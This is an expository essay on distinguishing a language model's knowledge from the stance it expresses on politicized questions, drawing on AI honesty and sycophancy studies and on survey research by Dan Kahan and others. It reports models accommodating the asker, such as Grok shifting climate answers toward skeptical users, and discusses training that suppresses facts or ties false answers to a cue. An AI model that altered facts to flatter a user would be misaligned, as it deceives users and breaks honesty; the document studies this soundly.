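# Separating what a language model knows from the stance it expresses on contested questions

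## What it means for a model to know one thing and say another

A large language model can answer the same politically charged question differently depending on the wording, what users have revealed about themselves, or the character it has been instructed to play. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still know the right one. Researchers in computer science, political science and philosophy try to separate what a model knows from the position it expresses. Tests of a model's honesty and claims that it is politically biased both depend on that separation.

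Take the claim that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. A researcher can put it to a model in at least four ways:

- directly: "Is human activity the main cause of recent global warming?"
- to a partisan persona: the same question, after the instruction "You are a conservative radio host who doubts climate science."
- from a partisan user: the same question, after the user has written "I am a conservative and I doubt climate science."
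- as a question about scientists: "What do climate scientists conclude is the main cause of recent global warming?"

A model may answer yes when asked a question directly and no when asked the same question while playing a radio host. The hard part is working out what changed between the two answers.

### How one model comes to speak from many viewpoints

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how developers first train a model on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The people who wrote that text disagree with one another, and to predict accurately the model has to continue each text as its writer would. It should predict more skepticism when continuing a skeptical newspaper column about the climate, and the textbook's conclusion when continuing a climatology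 textbook. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a model at this stage to an author who has to work out the psychology of every character in a story.

Developers then train the model to answer as an assistant. They show it instructions paired with good responses, ask human raters to compare its answers, and adjust it toward the answers that raters prefer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda 2026) gives an example of what the paired responses do. A model that has learned only prediction may follow "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. After the extra training, it uses what it already knew to answer "Paris".

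Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so models trained on their ratings learn, as a side effect, to agree with what users say they believe. Researchers call this sycophancy, though "accommodation to the asker" is a more neutral name.

### Three kinds of contested question

Political arguments about the climate mix three kinds of question. The main cause of recent warming is a politicized fact, meaning that the empirical question has a well-supported answer but political groups profess different beliefs about it. How much a carbon tax of a given size would slow economic growth is also an empirical question, but economists still dispute the answer. Whether rich countries owe poorer ones compensation for past emissions is a question of value, which no measurement would settle.

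A model can fully "know the answer" only in the case of the politicized fact, because only that case has a well-supported answer. On the carbon tax, a model can know the published estimates and why they differ, but if it gives a single confident figure, it claims more than anyone knows. On compensation, it can know who argues for what. A model that tells one user yes and another no about compensation is inconsistent, and perhaps sycophantic, but it has not departed from a correct answer.

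Timoneda's experiment, which tested six AI systems on five topics, reflects this distinction in its scoring. On a scale from 0 to 10, Timoneda set a target of 10 for climate change, to represent the scientific consensus that warming is human-caused and serious. For abortion and Catalan independence, the target was a neutral band from 4 to 6. But the climate target combines two claims. "Human-caused" describes what has happened, while "serious" also involves a forecast and a judgment about how much the harm matters.

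### Knowledge, stance and honesty

A model *knows* a fact, in the operational sense, if it answers correctly and consistently when nothing in the prompt favors another answer, and also uses the fact in later reasoning. To test whether a model knows that humans are causing global warming, a researcher would ask the direct question repeatedly, in different words, then ask something that depends on the answer, such as whether cutting carbon dioxide emissions would slow the warming. A model that states the consensus but then reasons as though the sun were responsible does not know the fact in this sense.

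A *stance* is the position that a model's answer expresses on a question in a given conversation. The same model can take different stances on global warming in different conversations. It can also take no stance. Timoneda counts an answer that lays out both sides without endorsing either as a refusal, reasoning that declining to judge differs from holding a moderate view.

A *persona* is the character a model speaks as. The helpful assistant that users normally meet is one persona. Others come from further training or from a system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation that tell the model how to behave or which character to play. The model therefore answers even the direct question as some persona. The direct question is useful because neither the instructions nor the user push the model toward a particular answer.

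*Accuracy* is how well a model's measured beliefs match the truth, and *honesty* is how well its assertions match those beliefs. The honesty benchmark MASK makes the same distinction. A model that believes the sun drives recent warming, and says so in every context, is honest but inaccurate. If a model knows the actual cause but denies it when the user is a skeptic, it is being dishonest even though its belief is accurate.

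### Whether a model has beliefs at all

The words "as measured" avoid a philosophical dispute about whether a chatbot has opinions at all. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot plays whatever part the preceding text has set up, and that there is no speaker with opinions behind it, only "role-play all the way down". They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then regenerates the reply that reveals the object, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never picked one.

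On this view, the skeptical radio host and the assistant that accepts the consensus are both roles, with no model underneath that privately accepts the consensus. The analogy is limited, because no secret object exists during the game, whereas the conclusions of climate science appear in the training text. Shanahan and colleagues also allow that a model can have incorrect information stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They wrote mainly about models before assistant training and called that training's effect on the metaphor unclear. A later paper, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), still warns against taking belief literally in simple chatbots, but accepts that people can usefully describe them as role-playing an entity with beliefs.

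Marks and colleagues share much of this picture but give one character a special place. They argue that assistant training refines a particular persona, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. On their account, beliefs belong to the Assistant as they would to a character in a novel, and attributing them to the underlying model is more doubtful. It then makes sense to ask what the Assistant thinks causes warming, and asking directly is the natural way to do so. They are unsure how complete the account is and, in particular, leave open whether the underlying model might have goals of its own that no character accounts for.

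Other researchers define "belief" purely operationally, so that a system has a belief if attributing one to it predicts what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by giving models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions or bets. They fitted a single hidden number between 0 and 1 to each case to represent the model's degree of belief, and required the chance of each choice to rise with that number. If a model's answers were inconsistent with one another, no single number could predict them.

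For the most capable models, a belief expressed as one number and inferred from some of the answers put the remaining answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow, so some beliefs are better attributed to one conversation than to the model as a whole. The study did not test partisan personas or partisan users, and the coherence it found may not carry over to them.

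The operational use is enough for the warming example, because a researcher can ask whether one inferred belief predicts a model's answers about the climate without deciding who, if anyone, holds that belief.

### Why an answer comes out wrong or slanted

A model that says natural cycles caused most of the recent warming may not know the true cause. It may be making up an answer, or it may have wrong information in its weights. Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating the answer many times to tell which. The replies will differ widely in meaning if the model is making things up, but will stay much the same if its weights contain wrong information.

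The model may be *playing a persona*. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have written the mistake on purpose, or may not know the correct boiling point. If the model gets the cause right elsewhere, the radio host's denial is like the author's deliberate mistake.

The model may be *accommodating the asker*, which is easy to confuse with playing a persona because both can involve the same political label. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes in language models, distinguishes the two by opening the prompt with either "You are a ...", which assigns an identity to the model, or "I am a ...", which assigns one to the user. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) also separate the identity a user discloses from the opinion the user states.

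Finally, training may have *suppressed or replaced the fact*. It may have taught the model not to state a fact that is still in place, or put a different claim where the fact was. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) cites 2025 work by Slocum and colleagues in which further training implanted claims that behaved much like real knowledge, although those that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle.

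The four versions of the warming question make six pairs, and each pair can provide evidence against some of these explanations. In the table, "right" means that the answer names human activity. The question about scientists includes no persona and no information about the user.

| Pair of answers | Counts against | Leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct right, persona wrong | Missing or replaced fact; accommodation, if the user revealed nothing | Persona; a prompt that changed the belief itself |
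| Direct right, partisan user wrong | Missing or replaced fact; assigned persona | Accommodation; a role picked up from the user's remarks |
| Direct wrong, scientists right | Ignorance of what scientists conclude; accommodation | Suppression; replacement; a default persona that rejects the consensus |
| Persona wrong, partisan user right | Missing or replaced fact; accommodation to that user | Persona; a prompt that changed the belief itself |
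| Persona wrong, scientists right | Ignorance of what scientists conclude | Persona; suppression; replacement |
| Partisan user wrong, scientists right | Ignorance of what scientists conclude | Accommodation; suppression; replacement |

All of this assumes that the researcher has repeated each question often enough to know that the answers are stable, and that training did not tie the wrong answer to a cue. A developer could train a model to deny human influence only when a conservative asks, and its answers would look the same as accommodation.

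The direct question matters most because it lets a researcher tell whether the persona changed the model's answer. A right answer about scientists shows that the model has their conclusion available, but a speaker can report a conclusion and still reject it, as the law professor Dan Kahan found when he surveyed people. So a model that reports the consensus correctly but denies it as the radio host might also have denied it without the persona.

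Timoneda provides real data for the direct question and the partisan user. Scripted users revealed over several messages that they doubted or accepted the evidence on climate change, then asked about it and pressed twice for a direct answer. In a comparison condition, the user revealed nothing beforehand. Average scores for strong skeptics and strong accepters differed by less than 0.2 points for the systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. Google's Gemma stayed with the consensus when it answered, but took a position in only 52 and 58 percent of its replies to the two groups of skeptics. xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 in the comparison condition and 6.78 with strong skeptics.

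Grok plainly knows the fact, and nobody had assigned it a persona, so accommodation is the most likely explanation. Most of its replies to skeptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is, while roughly a quarter called the warming mostly natural. Part of the drop from 9.64 to 6.78 seems to come from having had a conversation at all, because replies to strong accepters of the evidence also averaged lower, at 8.35. The gap between 8.35 and 6.78 therefore better measures how far Grok leaned toward the user.

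This can happen even when users don't state their politics. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) put real conversations from people of known age, gender and ethnicity before yes-or-no factual questions on politically charged topics, including climate change. The two models they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, shifted toward a conservative worldview for older users and a liberal one for younger users. The researchers measured the probability of "yes" against "no", so a shift did not necessarily reverse an answer. A direct question is better asked in a fresh conversation, since even earlier small talk can carry cues about the user.

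A harder problem is that a prompt might change what the model believes, not just the stance it expresses. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. With the more theatrical scenarios in MASK, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that a model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may in some cases be better described as honest.

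Researchers could try something similar on the radio host by telling it to stop role-playing and asking about warming again. A return to the consensus would favor the persona explanation. I suspect the two cases aren't equal, however, because a model has little besides its training and its prompt from which to infer which model it is, whereas an instruction to play a skeptic contains no evidence about the climate. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play historical figures changed its statements but had little effect on the readings of truth probes, which are classifiers applied to a model's internal activity.

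Comparing a model's answers doesn't always show whether it knows a fact. If a model names natural cycles as the cause of global warming both when asked directly and when asked what scientists conclude, it may never have learned the fact, training may have replaced it, or training may have suppressed it in answers to both questions. All three would produce the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) or know what its training contained.

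## How survey researchers separate knowledge from identity

Survey researchers also need to separate what people know from the stance they express, and they have only the answers to work from. When an American tells a pollster that humans did not evolve from other animals, the answer might reflect ignorance of biology or loyalty to a religious community that rejects evolution. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by rewording the question so that a correct answer no longer commits the respondent to a side, and by paying respondents for correct answers.

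### Testing a question as well as the people who answer it

Dan Kahan's *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015) makes the most detailed case for rewording survey questions. In the spring of 2014, Kahan gave 2,000 US adults an 18-item online test of science comprehension. Some items covered basic facts, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Others required reasoning about probabilities or resisting an intuitive but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Only 13 percent of respondents worked out that the ball costs five cents.

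Kahan scored the test with item response theory, which gives each person an ability, written θ (theta), and each question its own curve. The curve gives the chance of a correct answer at every level of ability. In the two-parameter version, the formula is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Statisticians usually scale θ so that the average person scores 0 and one standard deviation equals 1. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises around that point.

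On the electron question, people of average comprehension had about a 70 percent chance of being right, and people one standard deviation below average had about a 50 percent chance. Those figures imply a b of −1 and an a of about 0.85. Fewer people knew which gas makes up most of the atmosphere. People of average comprehension had about a 20 percent chance of being right, and only at one standard deviation above average did the chance reach 50 percent, so b is 1 and a is about 1.4. When a is close to zero, the curve is flat, which means that people who understand more science are no more likely to answer correctly and the question is a poor measure of science comprehension.

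A question can have a steep curve in one group and a flat one in another. Researchers check for this with a test of *differential item functioning*, which compares people from two groups who have the same ability θ. If the question measures the same ability in both groups, these people are equally likely to answer correctly. If their chances differ, something about the group other than ability affects the answer.

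Matching people on ability matters because groups can differ in their average scores. More religious people scored slightly lower on Kahan's test (a correlation of −0.17), but that difference cannot explain a gap between religious and nonreligious people with the same score. The method assumes the rest of the test is fair to both groups. Kahan showed that the curves for religious and nonreligious respondents matched on three other questions, including those about electrons and the atmosphere.

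### The evolution question

Kahan applied this test to a true-or-false statement from the National Science Foundation's surveys: "Human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals." His model predicted that, at average comprehension, about 80 percent of less religious respondents would answer correctly, compared with about 30 percent of more religious ones. The two groups were defined as one standard deviation below and above average on a scale that combined prayer, church attendance and the importance of religion in a person's life.

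Among more religious people, the chance of answering the evolution question correctly fell slightly as science comprehension rose. Someone in the top 1 percent on the science test had about a 79 percent chance of solving a probability problem that only 8 percent of the sample got right. A religious person with the same science score had about a 23 percent chance of answering the evolution question correctly.

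Half the sample saw the statement in that form, and the other half saw it with "According to the theory of evolution" added at the start. Both versions were true-or-false questions and differed only in that phrase. With the phrase added, correct answers rose from 55 percent to 81 percent, and the gap between religious and nonreligious respondents disappeared. In both groups, people with better comprehension were now more likely to answer correctly.

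Kahan concludes that the plain statement measures people's identity, while the added clause lets religious respondents show what they know without disowning their community. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, also judged the National Science Foundation's Big Bang question an unreliable measure of science literacy among even modestly religious people.

A later experiment in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, supports part of this. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) reports that more people answered correctly when asked what scientists believe. More also answered correctly when asked about the evolution of elephants instead of humans, even without any mention of scientists. The elephant result could reflect sincere belief, though, since a person can hold that elephants evolved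 and that God created humans separately.

Kahan also cites older studies in which people who said they believed in evolution understood natural selection no better than those who said they did not. That claim now looks too strong. In a representative survey of 1,100 Americans with a detailed measure of evolution knowledge, *No Missing Link* found that people who knew more about the theory were more likely to accept it. Religious identity can still explain much of the gap Kahan found, but knowledge of evolution seems to matter too.

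### The climate question and the climate test

Kahan asked the same 2,000 people whether there is solid evidence that the earth has warmed over the past few decades and, if so, whether the cause is mostly human activity or mostly natural patterns. He counted an answer as correct only if the respondent accepted both the warming and the human cause. At average science comprehension, liberal Democrats had close to an 80 percent chance of answering correctly, and conservative Republicans less than 20 percent. At one standard deviation above average, the figures were 90 percent and 13 percent.

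Conservatives who understood more science did not accept human-caused warming more often, so a poor understanding of science does not explain why conservatives rejected it. Kahan argues that one person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, while breaking with friends and colleagues on the subject can hurt that person. In his account, people therefore have good reason to hold their group's position, and skilled reasoners are better at defending it. In the same sample, people's ratings of the risk from global warming correlated with their politics (−0.65) about as strongly as party and ideology correlated with each other (0.64).

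Kahan then tried to measure what people knew about climate science without asking them to take a side. He wrote a nine-item test and opened most of the items with "Climate scientists believe that" or something similar. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Measuring what people know about climate science* explains that people who correctly agree that fossil fuels cause warming often also agree, wrongly, that sulfur emissions do. Kahan therefore also included alarming statements that scientists do not accept, so that people could not score high just by being worried.

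| What respondents judged | Scored as correct | Percent correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warming will flood many coastal regions | True | 81 |
| Which of four gases raises temperatures | Carbon dioxide | 75 |
| The 2000s were warmer than the 1990s | True | 69 |
| Nuclear power contributes to warming | False | 52 |
| Warming will have positive as well as negative effects | True | 51 |
| Added carbon dioxide will reduce photosynthesis | False | 32 |
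| Warming will increase the risk of skin cancer | False | 31 |
| Warming has already made hurricanes more frequent and severe | False, based on a 2013 UN climate assessment | 21 |
| Melting of the North Pole ice cap would raise sea levels | False, because the ice already floats | 14 |

Scores on this test had no meaningful relationship to politics, or to whether people believed that humans were causing global warming. They rose with general science comprehension equally on the left and the right. A conservative Republican with an average climate score had a better than 70 percent chance of knowing that scientists expect coastal flooding, and about a 70 percent chance of wrongly thinking that scientists expect more skin cancer. A liberal Democrat with the same score had an 80 percent chance of making that mistake. The people with the highest climate scores were the most divided over whether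 humans were causing the warming.

Kahan infers that both parties have absorbed the message that scientists consider warming dangerous, though neither knows much of the detail. That seems right, but none of the nine items covers whether scientists think humans are the *main cause* of the warming, which is where the parties divide. Most of the items are about the effects of warming and presuppose that humans cause it. The closest is the question about gases, which a person could get right by elimination because the alternatives to carbon dioxide were hydrogen, helium and radon. Kahan compared two versions of one statement about evolution, but the climate study has no such pair, so it is weaker evidence that conservatives know what scientists conclude about the cause.

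### Paying people to be right

Paying respondents for correct answers gives them another reason to be accurate without changing the question. Political scientists have mostly used this method on questions about the economy, where supporters of the president's party tend to report better conditions than opponents do. For example, unemployment fell from 7.1 percent in 1980 to 5.5 percent in 1988, mostly under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 survey, more than 80 percent of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved since 1980, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did.

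Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether partisans believe the answers they give to factual questions. They ran two nationally representative surveys during George W. Bush's presidency, one with 618 people in 2004 and one with 1,511 in 2008. Each included five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to stop people from looking up the answers. A randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008.

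Prior and colleagues measured partisan bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in the direction that flattered the respondent's party minus the percentage that were wrong in the other direction. Without payment, the figures were 39.6 and 28.1 percent, for a bias of 11.5 points. With payment, they were 34.8 and 28.7 percent, so the bias fell to 6.1 points, a little over half its original size.

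Another group in the 2008 survey received no money but read a message saying that it was really important to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 9.9 points with no incentive, 3.8 points with payment and 3.4 points with the message. The standard error on each reduction was between 3 and 4 points, so the data cannot show whether payment or the message worked better. The results suggest that a sentence of instruction can achieve much of the reduction in bias that payment does.

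A smaller bias does not necessarily mean that people revealed more knowledge. The message raised the share of correct answers only from 33.2 to 33.5 percent. Respondents made fewer errors that favored their party and more that did not. Prior and colleagues had anticipated this, and suggest that people trying to be accurate may overcorrect for their own partisanship. Payment raised the share of correct answers somewhat more, from 32.3 to 36.5 percent across the two surveys.

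*Expressive answering*, or partisan cheerleading, is using a factual question to support one's side. But Prior and colleagues describe several reasons people give answers that favor their party, and only some involve hiding a belief. A respondent might know the truth and report something else, stop searching their memory once something agreeable comes to mind, or not know the answer and guess that the economy is doing badly because the other party is in charge. Paying for correct answers can change all of these behaviors, so a smaller partisan gap does not show how many people were knowingly giving false answers.

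Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people for correct answers, and in one of their two experiments they paid people for admitting that they did not know as well. Paying for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. Adding payment for "don't know" cut it further, which suggests that some confident partisan answers were guesses. Their reduction isn't directly comparable with the one in Prior and colleagues' surveys, because they left out questions on which the parties had not differed.

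Expressive answering also differs from what Kahan describes. Someone answering expressively supports their side with an answer they don't believe or haven't thought about. On Kahan's account, a conservative may have reasoned carefully and sincerely come to disbelieve in human-caused warming because disbelief protects their place in a group. A $2 offer might change the expressive answer, but there is less reason to expect it to change the sincere one.

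### Whether the reworded question still measures belief

The obvious objection to Kahan's method is that "climate scientists believe that humans are causing the warming" and "humans are causing the warming" are different claims. An atheist can explain what the Catholic Church teaches about communion without believing any of it. A conservative could likewise report correctly what climate scientists believe, deny that humans are causing the warming when asked directly, and be sincere both times.

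Kahan raised this objection himself in the Cultural Cognition Project's *They've already gotten the memo!* and called it reasonable but unconvincing. One of his replies is that hardly anyone claims to reject science. In surveys, people on both sides of the climate debate say that the scientific consensus supports their own view. If conservatives knew what scientists had concluded and disagreed with it, we would expect more of them to say so.

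Those same surveys also count against Kahan's reading. If people who deny human-caused warming also deny that scientists agree on it, they may not know what scientists think. Kahan answers that a blunt question about consensus also prompts people to express their identities, because skeptics hear it as an accusation of stupidity. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because he treats answers to a question about scientists as knowledge when there is no partisan gap, and answers to a similar question as expressions of identity when there is one. The item curves offer a partial check, since correct answers that reflect knowledge should become more common as comprehension rises.

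Kahan's other main reply is that the climate test is useful whatever people believe, because recognizing the weight of scientific opinion is a form of understanding. This is a good defense of the test, but in making it Kahan gives up the stronger claim that respondents privately accept what the scientists say.

His evidence from southeast Florida comes closer to measuring belief. Residents of four counties there disagreed about human-caused warming along the usual party lines, yet overwhelmingly agreed that officials should help reduce the risk from rising seas. People who support public action against a danger presumably think it is real, but they could still attribute the rising seas to natural causes.

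In follow-up data from the Cultural Cognition Project, people who believed in human-caused warming and people who did not gave similar answers about what climate scientists think. Kahan corrected the graph twice because the error bars were about half as wide as they should have been and one item was mislabeled. He argued that the differences were still much too small to explain the political divide. The data concern the views people attribute to scientists, so they cannot resolve the objection about belief.

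Paying respondents for correct answers has a version of the same problem. Few people dispute the official unemployment rate, so someone who wants the money has good reason to report their best estimate of it. But if asked about the cause of global warming, a skeptic who wants the money would give whatever answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct. Their answer would then reflect what they think experts, or at least researchers, believe, rather than their own view.

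Question format alone can also change people's answers. In September 2018, Matthew Motta and three colleagues asked 7,019 US adults about human-caused climate change, using one of eight question formats for each person. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Do Most Americans Believe in Human-Caused Climate Change?*, acceptance ranged from 50 to 71 percent overall and from 29 to 61 percent among Republicans, depending on the format. The sample was not nationally representative, so the differences between formats are more informative than the percentages.

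The formats differed in whether respondents could choose "don't know", whether they first read that greenhouse gas emissions cause climate change, and whether they picked from a list of positions or rated their agreement with one statement. The agreement scale raised acceptance the most. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and Motta and colleagues suggest that Republicans may also have found it harder to identify their party's position without a list of alternatives.

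This matters for Kahan's climate results because he measured belief by asking people to choose between causes, but mostly used true-or-false statements when he asked about scientists. In seven of the eight true-or-false items, "true" was the more alarming answer, so people who tend to agree with any statement would look much like people who believe scientists are alarmed. That tendency can't explain all the results, since only about half of respondents agreed with the statements about nuclear power and about mixed effects, while more than four in five got the North Pole item wrong. But the parties' answers may be similar partly because of the true-or-false format.

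The evolution experiment holds up better. Format effects can be as large as the 26-point rise from Kahan's added clause, but Motta and colleagues found no difference in how the formats affected Republicans and Democrats. Kahan's clause had a much larger effect on religious respondents than on nonreligious ones, as expected if religious identity had been lowering their scores. Some of that difference was unavoidable, because about 80 percent of nonreligious respondents already answered correctly, which left that group less room to improve.

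### What changes when the respondent is a model

Researchers now ask language models what scientists or partisans believe, much as Kahan asked people. His explanation doesn't apply to models, because it depends on people risking their friends or their place in a group, and a model has neither. If a model denies human-caused warming when asked directly but reports the scientific consensus correctly, the cause must be something else, such as a persona, tailoring the answer to the asker, or training that suppressed the fact. The pattern of answers could still resemble that of people, because models learn from text in which people express their identities.

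Payment doesn't carry over to language models either. A researcher can offer a model $2 in a prompt, but the model has no use for the money, and the offer is just more text for it to respond to. The appeal for accuracy is easier to reuse, since developers train models to follow instructions. If the answer changes, though, the researcher still has to work out whether the instruction brought out what the model knew or led it to play a more careful character.

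Models are much easier to question repeatedly than people. Kahan gave the two versions of the evolution statement to different people, since someone who saw both might have adjusted the second answer to fit the first. A researcher can put both versions to the same model thousands of times, in separate conversations with no memory of one another, and compare the answers directly. But unlike a poll of ten thousand people, ten thousand answers from one model only show how that model responds to that wording. The estimate can be very precise, but repetition doesn't remove any distortion caused by the question's format.

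Differential item functioning may be the most useful idea to borrow, with researchers comparing personas instead of groups. Suppose a model playing a skeptical radio host denies that humans are causing global warming. The researcher can also ask the host about electrons and the gases in the atmosphere. If the host answers those questions as well as the default assistant does, the persona has changed the politicized answer but not the other science answers. If the host gets them wrong too, the model may be playing someone who knows little science, and the denial would then be weaker evidence of the host's politics.

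## Prompts that ask what someone else believes

A researcher can also change whose belief the question is about without changing the model's character. Kahan did this with people by adding "According to the theory of evolution" to a survey item. Researchers have used at least four such prompts with models, shown here with the claim about global warming.

| Whose belief | Example | Correct answer | What a correct answer shows |
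| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | "What do climate scientists conclude is the main cause of recent warming?" | Human activity | The model can report the scientific consensus |
| A party's supporters | "Do most Republican voters believe that human activity is the main cause?" | Whatever surveys of Republicans find | The model knows something about public opinion |
| The user | "I believe that natural cycles are the main cause. Do I believe that?" | Yes | The model kept track of what the user wrote |
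| A named source | "Rate your agreement with this text, written by a climate scientist." | None | Nothing alone; researchers compare ratings of the same text under different names |

None of these prompts shows directly that the model accepts the claim. The question about experts comes closest, because on a politicized fact the experts' conclusion is also the well-supported answer. But a model that ignored the words "climate scientists" and just answered the question about the climate would give the same reply. The question about voters avoids this problem, since a correct answer may require the model to report a belief it would reject if asked directly.

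Asking a model what scientists conclude also differs from telling it what a scientist has concluded. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took general-knowledge exam questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the sentence attributed it to an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when the user stated it as a personal belief. It made little difference whether the model expected the user or only an independent grader to see its answer. The models seem to have treated the attributed claim partly as evidence, so a prompt that supplies a scientist's view can change the answer it was meant to reveal.

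Even a vague attribution can reduce how much a statement changes a model's estimate. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models new information about an everyday scene and measured how far it moved their estimate of a hypothesis. In 13 of 15 setups, the estimate moved less when the information began with "Someone said that" than when it began with "Here is something else you learned". The difference ranged from 2 to 9 percentage points.

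### Keeping the user's belief apart from the facts

A model can only report someone's false belief correctly if it keeps that belief separate from the facts. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a benchmark called KaBLE, which puts each of 1,000 sentences, half true and half false, into 13 question templates. In one template, the model must judge whether the sentence is true. In another, it must answer "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" with yes, no or undeterminable. The correct answer is yes even when X is false, because the question is about what the user believes.

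A later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covered 24 models. Nature Asia's press release about the article, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that models from GPT-4o (May 2024) onward were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 percent for older models. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X", accuracy fell by only 1.6 percent for the newer models and 15.5 percent for the older ones.

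That difference is encouraging for questions about scientists or voters, which are also about third parties. But KaBLE states Mary's belief in the prompt, whereas a model asked about Republican voters has to recall what they believe.

Even the newest models in that study are now old. Nguyen and Salim repeated the first-person task with ten open-weight models, including Qwen 3.5, and 18 ways of expressing a belief (*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, 2026). With "I believe", accuracy averaged 28 percentage points lower on false claims than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt", with accuracy 14 points higher on false claims. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, so these results may not apply to the assistants that most people use.

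Nguyen and Salim's study explains many of the errors. The models could do the task, but they often judged whether a claim was true when the prompt had asked what the user believed. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43 percent of the responses mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those responses were correct 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the rest. Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that forbade fact-checking, and accuracy on false claims rose from 48 to 81 percent in prompts that used "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain". An instruction that required fact-checking lowered it to 37 percent.

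So a wrong answer here can be a sign that the model knows the fact in question. Suppose a user writes "I believe that natural cycles caused the recent warming. Do I believe that?" and the model replies "No, human activity caused it." The model has failed the task but shown that it can state the fact. A correct "yes" would have given no evidence of what the model knows about the climate. The error is also nearly the opposite of accommodating the user, since the model overrides what the user says they believe.

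### Whether models know what partisans believe

A model that misreports what Republicans think about the climate may simply be wrong about Republicans. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested whether models have a related kind of knowledge, which is how much political parties emphasize different issues. The answer key came from the Manifesto Project, whose trained coders sort each segment of a party's manifesto into a policy category and report the percentage of segments in each.

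Attia and Chudziak asked seven models about eight parties in Japan and South Korea. In one version, the model named which of a country's four main parties emphasized an issue the most and which the least. In the other, it rated a single party's emphasis on an issue on a four-level scale, from less than 1 percent of the party's manifesto to more than 10 percent. The comparison column below gives the best score possible from giving the same reply every time, such as always choosing the same party or level.

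| Task | Models correct (%) | Best fixed reply (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1 | 22.2 |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3 | 27.8 |
| Place one party at the exact level | 22.4 | 37.9 |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8 | 80.7 |

The models were much better at ordering the parties than at placing them. Placement scores were low partly because the prompt told the models to admit when they were unsure, and Claude Sonnet did so on more than half the items. But excluding all such replies raises exact accuracy only to about 26 percent. The models also tended to overstate the priority of issues, calling an issue a moderate or core priority 72 percent of the time, when the manifestos justified that 34 percent of the time. When the prompt supplied the correct levels, placement accuracy rose to 96 percent, so the models understood the scale.

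Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn the order because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but rarely write what share of a manifesto concerns welfare. If the same is true of public opinion about the climate, a model would be more reliable on whether Republicans or Democrats are more likely to accept human-caused warming than on how many Republicans accept it. This is an extrapolation, since the study measured emphasis in party documents, not the parties' stances or their voters' beliefs.

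Two studies that compare models with survey data on American partisans give different impressions of the models' accuracy. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' predictions of how Democrats and Republicans would answer questions with their actual answers. Nearly all the models exaggerated the difference between the parties, and did so more than human predictors. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a chatbot playing a Republican reflected Republicans' attitudes toward environmentally friendly products far more accurately than Democrats' guesses did. However, those guesses were easy to improve on, because they underestimated Republicans' attitudes by about one and a half standard deviations.

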